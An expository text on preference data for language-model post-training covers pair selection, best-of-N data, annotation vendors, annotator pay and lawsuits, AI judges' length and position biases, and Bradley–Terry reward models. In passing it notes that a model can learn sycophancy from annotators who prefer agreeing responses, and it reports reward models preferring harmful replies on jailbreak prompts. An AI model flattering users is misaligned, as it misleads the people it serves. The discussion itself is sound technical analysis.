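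### Labelling only the informative pairs

Generating a response usually costs much less than having a person judge one, so a developer can generate many responses to each prompt and pay for judgements on only a few of the possible pairs. Eight responses make 28 pairs. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) work out which pairs to label.

Each pair $e$ has a vector $g_e$, the direction in which the policy's parameters would move to widen the gap between the two responses' DPO scores. A judgement on the pair gives evidence about that direction. If the responses are nearly identical, $g_e$ is close to zero and the judgement is almost worthless. The method chooses a distribution $D$ over pairs that minimises

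$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left(I(\theta)\,\Sigma_D(\theta)^{\dagger}\right),\qquad \Sigma_D(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{e\sim D}\left[g_e g_e^{\top}\right].$$

Here $\Sigma_D$ measures how much evidence the selected pairs give about each direction, and the dagger denotes a form of matrix inverse. The matrix $I$ gives more weight to directions that strongly affect the policy's probabilities. The criterion is to gather evidence where uncertainty would harm the final policy most.

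If two directions matter equally and each pair is informative about only one of them, an even split of the labels gives a sum of inverse shares of 1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4. A 90–10 split gives 1/0.9 + 1/0.1, or about 11.1. Han and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, the policy's shortfall from the best possible one scales with this sum divided by the number of labels. The 90–10 split would therefore need about 2.8 times as many labels for the same result.

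The criterion doesn't need any judgements in advance, but it depends on the best policy's parameters. Nobody knows these, so the researchers substitute the starting model's parameters. In theory, this works if training doesn't change the parameters much. The researchers also replace the exact gradients with differences between the model's internal representations of the two responses, which take much less computation.

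They tested the method on two language tasks:

- *IMDb film reviews.* The aim was to make GPT-2-large write positive reviews, with a budget of 175 labelled pairs. In one version, the method picked 175 of 1,000 prompts that had two responses each. In the other, it picked one pair from eight responses to each of 175 prompts. Both versions gave more positive sentiment for a given KL divergence than simply taking the first pairs available.
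- *HH-RLHF.* The method picked 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 existing pairs to train Pythia-2.8B. At both budgets and all three sampling temperatures, GPT-4.1 preferred the resulting model's responses to the dataset's chosen ones more often than it did after training on the same number of arbitrary pairs.

These baselines are easy to beat. In a small simulation against competing selection methods, the policy's shortfall was 4–44% smaller than with one of them and 58–61% smaller than with another. The HH-RLHF pairs already existed, so that experiment is evidence for choosing well among existing pairs. Only the small IMDb test covers generating extra responses to choose between.

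### What picking the best of several does

Best-of-$N$ selection is a simpler way to use extra responses. The developer samples $N$ responses and marks the best as chosen and either the worst or a random other one as rejected. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* that changing $N$ changes the reward a model learns from these pairs.

Suppose one response is better than 90% of what the generator writes and another is better than 50%. If the rejected responses are independent samples from the same generator, a reward model with unlimited data scores the two about $(N-1)\ln(0.9/0.5)$ apart. With $N=2$ the gap is 0.59, and under the Bradley–Terry model the better response wins 64% of the time. With $N=16$ the gap is 8.8 and the better response wins 99.98% of the time. The better response scores higher in both cases, but the size of the gap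 depends on how the developer built the dataset as well as how good the responses are.

Wider gaps make the order easier to learn from a few pairs. But a large $N$ selects mostly extreme responses, so the data contain few comparisons between middling ones. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, $N=2$ beat $N=8$ by up to 10 points of accuracy. With real prompts and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, larger values of $N$ helped when there were few pairs, but the advantage faded as the number of pairs grew. A reward model trained on 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with $N=2$, but it required generating twice as many responses.

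Each label takes more work, so the fourfold reduction in labels saves effort only if the judge can pick out the best response quickly, as with images, or if an existing reward model does the picking. Finding the best of $N$ responses with a knockout tournament takes $N-1$ comparisons, or 15 for 16 responses. Pukdee and colleagues state that it takes about $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but that is the number of rounds.

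The range of responses the generator produces also matters. On a safety dataset, adding more low-scoring responses improved the reward model, while adding more high-scoring ones hurt it considerably. This is probably because a reward model learns to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones when the data contain plenty of cases in between. All these results measure reward model accuracy, and a policy trained on the same pairs might behave differently.

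### On-policy or strong–weak pairs?

Tülu improved after training on pairs in which it wrote neither response. This seems to conflict with the case for on-policy data, but the experiments made different comparisons. Sun and colleagues compared a model's own responses with those from a varied pool, and a judge labelled both sets. Geng and colleagues compared strong–weak pairs with the judged Tülu 3 data. None of the experiments described here compares training on purely on-policy pairs with training on strong–weak pairs, using the same model and prompts.

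The evidence supports using on-policy pairs when the model already writes some good responses and a judge can recognise them. Strong–weak pairs have worked when the chosen responses were at least close to the model's own level and the rejected ones were clearly worse. Preferring a model's own responses to those of a smaller model in the same family combines the two ideas and would suit a developer with no stronger model to learn from, but it gained only 0.4 points in the one test here. The models trained in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the results apply to today's largest models.

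### A decision procedure

1. Take a few hundred prompts and generate two responses to each with the model and two with the candidate pool. Have the judge compare the model's responses with the pool's.
2. If the model's own responses win more than half the comparisons, use on-policy pairs. Otherwise start with the pool, and repeat the test after each round of training.
3. If judging the whole dataset costs too much, try strong–weak pairs. Pick a chosen generator that is about as good as the model or somewhat better, and a rejected one that is clearly worse. Judge a small sample for each quality that matters, including resistance to jailbreaks, to confirm that the stronger model really is better at it.
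4. Train a simple classifier to predict the label from length and formatting alone. If it does much better than chance, use more generators or limit the difference in length. Curci and colleagues found that mixing nine generators without a judge improved the average score for three of four models, though the results stayed well below those from judged data.
5. If people provide the labels, generate eight or so responses per prompt and select informative pairs. If an AI judge makes labels cheap, generate fewer responses per prompt and cover more prompts.
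6. Before the full run, train once on a small subset and once on the same subset with the labels reversed. If the reversed labels work just as well, the improvement isn't coming from the preferences, and more pairs of the same kind are unlikely to be worth buying.

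## Collecting the judgements and paying for them

Laboratories usually buy judgements of response pairs from data vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit and manage the annotators. Outsiders know little about how this work is done. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers released all of its human preference data along with their collection methods. Much of the public detail comes from two 2022 papers, by OpenAI and Anthropic, and from Lambert's description of buying such data.

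### Before the first comparison

The buyer first has to find a vendor with available annotators. According to Lambert, vendors favour customers who are well known or have large budgets, and they often discount the first batches so that new customers will keep buying. Some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Buyers have to book annotators for mathematics or coding weeks ahead, so a laboratory whose model is running late can't simply postpone the collection.

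The buyer and vendor then agree on written guidelines. OpenAI's guidelines for the final evaluation of InstructGPT define three qualities (helpful, truthful and harmless) and explain how to trade them off. In most cases, the more truthful and harmless response should win. The more helpful response should win if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject isn't high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, annotators should ask which response they would rather get from an assistant trying to help them with the task. OpenAI rewrote its instructions during the project and answered questions about odd cases in a shared chat room.

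OpenAI and Anthropic recruited labelers in nearly opposite ways. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. They also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to spot offensive speech. OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its own researchers on the flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies.

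Anthropic selected workers by their writing rather than by agreement. About 20 workers on the crowdwork site MTurk had produced roughly 80% of its data, and the researchers kept the ones whose conversations with the model were varied and sophisticated. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and writing was easy to spot-check. They let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. This was simple to run, but *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work, though they could have checked the addresses by clicking on them.

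A calibration round comes next. Annotators and researchers judge the same pairs, discuss their disagreements, and revise the guidelines where unclear wording caused them. People's standards shift over weeks of similar work, so one round isn't enough. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends repeating the calibration tasks and auditing the labels periodically.

### Six weeks of batches

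Lambert describes a smaller contract that costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The first weeks are partly for calibration, and the buyer should expect to throw away more data from the early batches than from the later ones. By week four or five, the data should be visibly improving the model.

That schedule works only if the buyer can train on each batch soon after it arrives. Training shows the buyer what to ask the vendor to change, so a team that is still building its software in week three can't give the vendor useful feedback. Lambert says some first-time buyers reach the last weeks with a model that hasn't improved, and have to keep paying for comparisons of its responses even though they have no confidence in it. He thinks laboratories have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that they never used to train a final model.

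Weekly delivery also lets the buyer replace the model that writes the responses. In the last five weeks or so of Anthropic's collection, the researchers gave the crowdworkers newly trained models about once a week. They collected 22,000 helpfulness comparisons this way, on top of 44,000 from the initial model and 52,000 from a version that picked the best of several samples. The new data contained more high-quality responses, and the crowdworkers preferred the models trained with it. Meta collected data for Llama 2, its 2023 model, in 14 stages. Both projects predate the newest models, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of the preference data behind those models comes from people.

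Each batch needs checking before it is used for training. A buyer can hide pairs with known answers among the real ones, repeat some pairs, and time each person. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built reward models from a mixture of human and automatic labels, trained annotators took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair. Ten seconds may be enough to compare two short jokes, but not two pages of code.

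Anthropic's researchers found it easier to encourage careful work on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, than on MTurk, where workers produced data much faster. When some models became slower to respond, workers pointed out that they were earning less for the same time, and Anthropic raised their pay.

### How often annotators agree

With two responses to choose from, two people who guess at random agree half the time. The 2022 figures are well above that and well below 100%:

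| Who is being compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training labellers, with each other | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| A second group of InstructGPT labellers, with each other | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| OpenAI researchers judging summaries (2020), with each other | 73% ± 4 |
| Anthropic researchers, with their crowdworkers | about 63% |

The second group of InstructGPT labelers came from the same vendors as the first but took no screening test. They still agreed with each other more often than the screened labelers did. The test may have selected for something other than consistency, or the second group may have had easier pairs to compare.

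Anthropic's 63% and OpenAI's 73% measure different things, though people often quote them together. Anthropic's figure is how often its researchers agreed with its crowdworkers. The two groups had different backgrounds and no shared detailed guidelines. The figure comes from only about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected were a poor sample. On those comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though Anthropic had trained it only to predict the crowdworkers' judgements. This is probably because the crowdworkers' individual mistakes don't follow a pattern, so the reward model mostly learned what their judgements had in common.

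*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) has newer figures, although they are hard to compare with these. Its experts judged aesthetic quality both by comparing pairs and by scoring items one at a time. Each expert's ranking had a correlation with the group's of 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared pairs and 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored items. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. Experts who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus, so an unusually high tie rate is worth checking during collection.

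### Careless error and real disagreement

A single agreement figure doesn't reveal why people disagreed. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and each annotator finds it independently with probability $q$. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$q^2+(1-q)^2.$$

Setting this to InstructGPT's 0.726 gives $q\approx 0.84$, so each annotator would be wrong about one time in six. But annotators who never make mistakes could also agree 72.6% of the time. If they all agree on 45% of the pairs and are evenly divided on the other 55%, any two of them will agree on all of the first kind and about half of the second, which is about 72.6% of all pairs.

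If annotators disagree because some of them make mistakes, paying three annotators per pair and taking the majority raises the share of correct labels from 84% to 93%. If they disagree because opinion is divided, the majority depends on which three people happened to get the pair, and three others might well reverse it. In that case, the extra labels are useful only as a record of the split, and only if the developer keeps the individual votes.

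Showing people the same pair again a week or two later helps to tell the cases apart. Annotators who slip at random would agree with their own earlier answers only about 73% of the time, while people with settled opinions would nearly always repeat themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes have no preference and give an answer only because the form requires one. Even a careful person may change such an answer, so the test isn't perfect. It also can't detect someone who has misunderstood the guidelines and makes the same mistake every time, but a pair with a known answer can.

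There is good evidence that a lot of disagreement isn't error. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental-health experts disagreed about AI responses because they worked from different professional frameworks and had different ideas of what a good response should do. More training in the guidelines wouldn't make such experts agree unless the guidelines made one framework the standard. InstructGPT's developers had no good way to find disagreements of this kind because, to save money, they bought only one label for most comparisons.

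### Whose preferences the labels record

OpenAI openly described whose preferences InstructGPT had learned. The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and 75% of the 19 who answered a survey were under 35. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who for most of the project had joined from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which biased the group towards the company's own networks. OpenAI's researchers wrote the guidelines and settled doubtful cases.

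Changing the guidelines can reverse which of two responses the same annotator marks as better. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first while collecting InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Under the first rule, a labeller would choose clear instructions for getting into a neighbour's house over a refusal; under the second, they would choose the refusal.

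Labelling guidelines can also have unintended effects. OpenAI instructed labellers to reward humility about the limits of the model's knowledge. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect the humility instruction was partly responsible.

OpenAI tested whether its reward models had learned only the habits of particular labellers. It split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of the group they hadn't seen 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose data they had trained on. So the individual labeller mattered little within this pool. But all five groups worked for the same employer under the same guidelines, so the result doesn't show how well the models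 would predict the choices of people who would never have applied for the job.

Differences between wider groups can be systematic. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites DICES, a dataset of safety judgements in which demographic factors predicted much of the disagreement. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work showing that majority voting can under-represent some groups. For example, suppose a fifth of the annotators belong to a group that objects to a certain kind of joke, and everyone else likes it. With one annotator per pair, the group's view decides 20% of the labels. With three annotators and a majority vote, the group needs at least two of the three places, so its share falls to about 10%. With five annotators, it falls to about 6%.

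Taking a majority vote removes careless errors, but it also removes minority opinions. Keeping every vote preserves those opinions in the data, although a reward model that gives each response a single score will still average over them. A developer can also give some people's votes more weight. InstructGPT's developers suggest doing this for text that disproportionately affects a minority group.

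### What annotators earn and what laboratories pay

In late 2026, advertised pay for this kind of work covers an enormous range. In October, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) listed rates that Bloomberg had found in recruiters' adverts: up to $400 an hour for a civil rights lawyer, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer. These are the rates that make headlines. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, from a job board that tracks the vendors' own listings, gives medians for each platform between 7 November and 4 December 2026:

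| Kind of work | Highest platform median, per hour | Lowest platform median, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 |
| Law | $141 | $20 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 |
| Software and IT | $110 | $30 |
| All work in English | $160 | $12 |

Each gap exists partly because platforms hire in different countries. But even among jobs open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. The listings also mix comparisons with other tasks, such as writing prompts or rubrics. For general work that requires no professional background, the lower end of the English range is probably the better guide.

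Workers can receive a good deal less than advertised. The Communications Workers of America union and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, 26% spent more than eight, and only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns about $11.76 for each hour at the computer. The sample is small and a union is not a neutral surveyor, but no advert includes this information.

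Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 per contractor per day. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports rates of $100 or more an hour for specialised professionals, and at $100 an hour, $133 covers a little over an hour of work. Most of the contractors are presumably working part-time, or for much less than the advertised expert rates.

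A laboratory that uses a vendor pays more than these figures, because the vendor's price also has to cover recruitment, managers, software, work that the buyer rejects, and profit. Lambert's $500,000 is a price of this kind. At the low end, *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair for labelling that its team organised itself. Fewer than 20 people did the work, some of them researchers who took no payment for it, and they made 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months.

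### Working conditions and lawsuits

The work is often insecure even when the pay is good. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a worker under the pseudonym Katya. Mercor required her to install monitoring software. She wrote prompts, ideal responses and lists of criteria for a customer her managers called only "the client". She liked the work and thought the pay was good. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Mercor's next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed.

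Several groups of workers have sued the vendors. Steve McKinney, a former Scale AI worker, filed a class action in San Francisco in December 2024, claiming that the company had misclassified its annotators as independent contractors. According to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), the complaint alleges that Scale attracted people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce their pay. Other allegations are that software took screenshots of workers' computers and that Scale cut pay when a task took longer than it had estimated.

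Scale disputed the claims. It has since agreed to pay $12.5 million without admitting liability, and the court has given preliminary approval, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million* by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees in such disputes. The settlement covers people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Gazetteer SF reports that the US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of the company. In a separate case from January 2025, described in *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*, six contractors on Scale's Outlier platform claim that disturbing material caused them severe psychological harm.

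Mercor faces similar claims. Koo (2026) reports in *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* that a suit filed in Texas in May 2026 alleges Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits. HR Dive describes at least four suits from April in which contractors seek damages over an alleged leak of their personal data. A settlement like Scale's doesn't establish whether such allegations are true.

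Conditions like these affect the data as well as the workers. More than half of the surveyed workers who had a set time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly got tasks for which they had too little training. A buyer who sees many careless errors should find out how the vendor pays people before deciding the annotators are bad.

### A worked budget

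This example budget uses round numbers for the time and the wage. A developer wants 50,000 comparisons, each takes 5 minutes, and annotators earn $30 an hour.

| Arrangement | Hours | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator per pair | 4,167 | $125,000 |
| Three annotators per pair | 12,500 | $375,000 |
| Three per pair, with the first sixth of the pairs discarded | 15,000 | $450,000 |
| One expert per pair at $90 an hour | 4,167 | $375,000 |
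| One expert per pair at $90 an hour, 20 minutes each | 16,667 | $1,500,000 |

These figures cover wages only. They exclude management, the vendor's profit and, except in the third row, rejected work. The expert rate of $90 is the median that AITraining.jobs gives for mathematics and science jobs open to US residents. To finish the second arrangement in six weeks, the vendor would need about 52 people working full-time. On these assumptions, a $500,000 contract could just about cover 50,000 pairs with three annotators each, if the vendor kept its other costs to a quarter of the contract price.

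The developer can reduce the wages by calling in a third annotator only when the first two disagree, because a third vote can't change the majority when they agree. If the first two agree 72.6% of the time, each pair needs an average of 2.27 labels, and the wages fall from $375,000 to about $284,000 without changing which response wins. The developer loses some dissenting votes, which matters if the aim is to study disagreement. Choosing informative pairs reduces the bill further because the developer needs fewer comparisons.

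Time per comparison affects the cost as much as the hourly rate does, and both rise with difficulty. The last row of the table is the most worrying because, as models improve, the pairs on which people's judgement is still useful tend to be those that take an expert twenty minutes.

### AI judges

An AI judge costs far less than a human one. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI had GPT-4o score four responses to each prompt from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, then made pairs from the scores (*Tulu 3*, 2024). Geng and colleagues put the cost at about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, or less than 4 cents per prompt and about 1 cent per response. At that rate, scoring both responses in each of the 50,000 pairs above would cost about $920, compared with $125,000 for one human judgement per pair.

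Cost is therefore rarely the obstacle, and the quality of the labels matters more. In work from 2023, strong AI judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on general chat, which *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes as comparable to the agreement between human annotators. But agreement depends on the task and on how expert the people are. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which evaluates a dental hygiene coach, cites an experiment in which two small judges each gave nearly the same scores every time but correlated only weakly with a human panel, so a consistent judge may still be wrong. The same paper cites conflicting evidence about size. In one study only the largest judges came close to people, while in another a panel of small judges from different families did better than one large judge.

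An agreement rate also doesn't measure how the errors are distributed, which matters more for training. Human errors are partly random and tend to cancel out over many labels. An AI judge's bias toward long responses is consistent, so more labels only make it easier for the trained model to learn. Suppose the longer of two equally good responses should win 50% of the time, but the judge picks it 65% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits those labels will score the longer response higher by $\ln(0.65/0.35)$, or about 0.62. Reinforcement learning will then push the model toward longer responses.

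*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* gives rough sizes for several documented biases of this kind. Some of these sizes were reported and others only expected, so they are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

- *Length.* Judges prefer longer responses regardless of quality, with an effect of perhaps 10–20%. Developers can limit the difference in length within each pair or tell the judge to penalise padding.
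- *Position.* Judges may favor whichever response comes first, or whichever comes second, by perhaps 5–15%. The usual remedy is to randomise the order. A stricter one is to judge each pair in both orders and keep only the results that match, which doubles the cost. Scoring each response in a separate prompt avoids the problem altogether but gives up the direct comparison.
- *Own style.* Judges prefer responses from themselves or from similar models, by perhaps 10–25%. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites later work that links this to how familiar the text is to the judge. A judge from another family may help.

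Own-style bias is the hardest to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a model may prefer its own response simply because that response is better. Tasks with checkable answers make the bias easier to identify, since a judge that prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one is not choosing the better response. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that uses this approach, and other work in which judges favoured models that behave similarly to themselves. Favouring similar models is a particular problem with on-policy data, where a judge related to the policy may reward the habits they share.

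Different AI judges have different biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four and found that three preferred longer responses, while the fourth, Skywork, did not. Two judges could agree with people equally often overall and still produce noticeably different models. Choosing an AI judge therefore determines whose preferences the data record, as hiring annotators does, but the developer usually can't find out who labelled the judge's training data or what guidelines they followed.

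Like AI judges, people tend to prefer long, well-formatted and confident responses. They also tend to prefer responses that agree with them, which a model can learn as sycophancy. Replacing an AI judge with hurried annotators at $15 an hour wouldn't necessarily reduce the length bias.

### When it pays to combine people and AI judges

The clearest evidence for combining human and automatic curation comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The team started with a small seed set and a pool of millions of preference pairs from other sources. Adding 12 million of these pairs without curation gave almost no improvement over the seed set. The team then curated the pool, first with human annotators involved and then automatically. Performance rose steadily, with the largest gains in the automatic stage. At the reported weekly rate, people labelled roughly 100,000 pairs, a tiny fraction of the pool.

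Human labels were worth their cost here because they guided the selection from a much larger and noisier collection. The comparison was between curated and uncurated data, so it doesn't show how well a good AI judge would have done on its own. In some cases neither human nor AI labels were necessary, as with the strong–weak pairs that matched the Tülu 3 data.

A developer who plans to rely on an AI judge can still use people to find out where it goes wrong. At the wages in the budget above, having three annotators label each of 400 pairs would cost $3,000. If the judge agrees with the majority 80% of the time, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Pairs where the longer response lost are worth checking separately, as are pairs where one response came from the judge's own model family. If the judge does badly on one of these groups, the developer can send that group to people and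 leave the rest to the judge. Microsoft AI does something similar by using a human-preference reward model alongside its AI judges.

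## Turning comparisons into a reward model

A reward model gives every response a number, but annotators never supplied any numbers. They only recorded which of two responses was better. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, connects the two. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$,

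$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and each extra point of difference multiplies the odds of winning by $e$, or about 2.7.

### The loss, with one worked pair

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded results as probable as possible. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of all $n$ results is the product of the probabilities of each one. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise:

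$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{c,i})-r(x_i,y_{r,i})\big).$$

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the chosen response wins is $\sigma(0.8)$, or 0.69. The loss is $-\ln 0.69$, or 0.37. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is $-(1-0.69)$, so this pair pushes the two scores apart with a weight of 0.31. If the gap were already 4, the predicted probability would be 0.98 and the weight would be only 0.02.

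Now suppose the annotator clicked the wrong button, so the response that scores 0.4 is recorded as the chosen one. The model gave this result a probability of 0.31, so the loss is 1.17. The weight rises to 0.69, more than twice what it would have been with the correct label, and it now pushes the scores in the wrong direction.

Occasional reversed labels do limited damage if similar pairs have enough correct ones. If a share $p$ of annotators prefer the first response, the average push on the reward gap is $p-\sigma(\text{gap})$. With 84% correct labels and a gap of 0.8, the push is 0.84 − 0.69, or 0.15 in the right direction. The gap stops growing at $\ln(0.84/0.16)$, or about 1.66. Random errors at this rate make the gap smaller without reversing it.

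However, most datasets have just one label per pair, and a large network can memorise it. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores grows. Pukdee and colleagues point out that no finite set of scores minimises the loss when the better response wins every time. According to Lambert, this is one reason developers usually go through the data only once. But in *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models, and eight of their best eighteen had gone through the data twice.

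### Building the network

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. The original last layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Developers replace it with a layer that has a single output, called a scalar head. In LLaMA 7B, the internal state after each token is a vector of 4,096 numbers, and the head computes a weighted sum of them:

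$$r(x,y)=\eta^{\top}\phi(x,y).$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is the vector at the marker that ends the response, and $\eta$ holds the head's weights. The head uses this position because only this position comes after the whole response. The same network scores each response in a pair separately, and the loss combines the two scores. Training only the head amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two vectors, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in a statistical survey of RLHF. Developers usually train the rest of the network as well.

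The reward model gives one score to the whole response. If a response with nine good paragraphs and an invented citation loses a comparison, the label doesn't indicate which part was responsible, so the reward model has to learn from many pairs that invented citations tend to lose. Lambert describes two more detailed alternatives. An outcome reward model estimates at every token whether the answer is correct, and a process reward model marks each step of the reasoning as correct, neutral or incorrect. Both need labels for correctness, so they suit mathematics better than tone.

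The starting model limits what the reward model can judge. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, reward models built from the 7B version of Qwen 2.5 Instruct were better at mathematics than 70B ones built from Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3. The choice of preference data made no clear difference in mathematics, but one dataset helped more with safety and the other with factual accuracy. Combining the two gave the best average for every starting model.

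Some developers change the loss to use more of what annotators recorded. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the gap before applying $\sigma$, with a larger margin for a stronger preference. With a margin of 3, the pair above would have a weight of 0.90 instead of 0.31. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk. For rankings, the Plackett–Luce model treats the order as a series of choices, first of the best response from the full set, then of the next best from those that remain. If three responses score 1.2, 0.4 and 0, the probability of that order is 0.57 × 0.60, or 0.34. This avoids treating the pairs from one ranking as independent evidence.

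### Scores have no shared zero

Adding 100 to both scores in the worked pair gives 101.2 and 100.4. The gap is still 0.8, and so are the predicted probability and the loss. The same is true if the added number differs from one prompt to the next. For any function $c(x)$ of the prompt,

$$\big(r(x,y_c)+c(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_r)+c(x)\big)=r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r).$$

The comparisons therefore can't determine $c(x)$. A poem that scores 5 isn't necessarily better than a tax explanation that scores 2, because the network may give higher scores to all responses to poetry prompts. A score above zero doesn't mean a response is good, either. Shifting all the scores to average zero across the dataset is a convenient convention, but the offsets between prompts remain arbitrary.

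This is harmless when a developer ranks several responses to the same prompt, but filtering a dataset with a fixed cut-off may remove whole topics instead of bad responses. Setting a cut-off requires extra information, such as absolute ratings.

### Judges that write or compare

A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write. A developer gives it instructions, the prompt and one or more responses, and it usually writes its reasoning before its verdict. It may score each response separately or compare two directly. An ordinary language model can do this without any preference data, which saves a lot of work, although some developers train models to be judges.

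The main cost is computing. A scalar reward model reads a response once and writes nothing. A judge has to generate its reasoning token by token. If each verdict takes 500 tokens, judging eight responses to one prompt costs roughly the following:

| Method | Verdicts or scores | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 8 | 0 |
| Judge scoring each response | 8 | 4,000 |
| Judge comparing pairs in a knockout | 7 | 3,500 |
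| Judge comparing every pair | 28 | 14,000 |
| Judge comparing every pair in both orders | 56 | 28,000 |

The knockout finds a winner but doesn't rank the other seven responses, and reinforcement learning needs a reward for each of them. Comparing every pair gives each response a reward, such as the share of comparisons it won. Comparing two responses directly lets the judge look for where they differ, but it introduces position bias. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines scalar scores with written reasoning to reduce computation.

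Whether the extra computing is worthwhile depends on the task. *Skill-RM* (2026) gives a judge a written evaluation procedure, with criteria and tools it can use when needed. On three general tests, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 83.9 as a plain judge and 86.2 with this procedure, while a scalar reward model less than a third of its size averaged 85.6. The judge with the procedure therefore used much more computing than the scalar model for a small gain. The gap was much larger on a test of ranking responses by how well they follow instructions, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation to the right one. The same scalar model scored 0.13, the plain judge 0.41 and the judge with the procedure 0.52. A scalar model may be enough for general quality, but a judge that can check each requirement is much better when the prompt contains many of them.

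### A single scale

Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* says that a single score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length, as well as the annotator's culture and the interface they used. One number can combine several qualities if the trade-off between them is always the same or depends on something in the prompt. For example, a reward model can learn that accuracy matters more than warmth in an answer about drug doses.

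A reward model can't learn a trade-off that depends on information it never sees. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information *hidden context*, which includes the annotator's identity and instructions. HH-RLHF is a convenient test because annotators judged some of its pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both together, without indicating which instructions applied. They then measured how often each model picked the more helpful of two ordinary responses, and how often it preferred a harmful response to a safe one on jailbreak prompts.

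| Training data | More helpful response preferred | Harmful response preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness pairs | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness pairs | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both | 68.2% | 25.1% |

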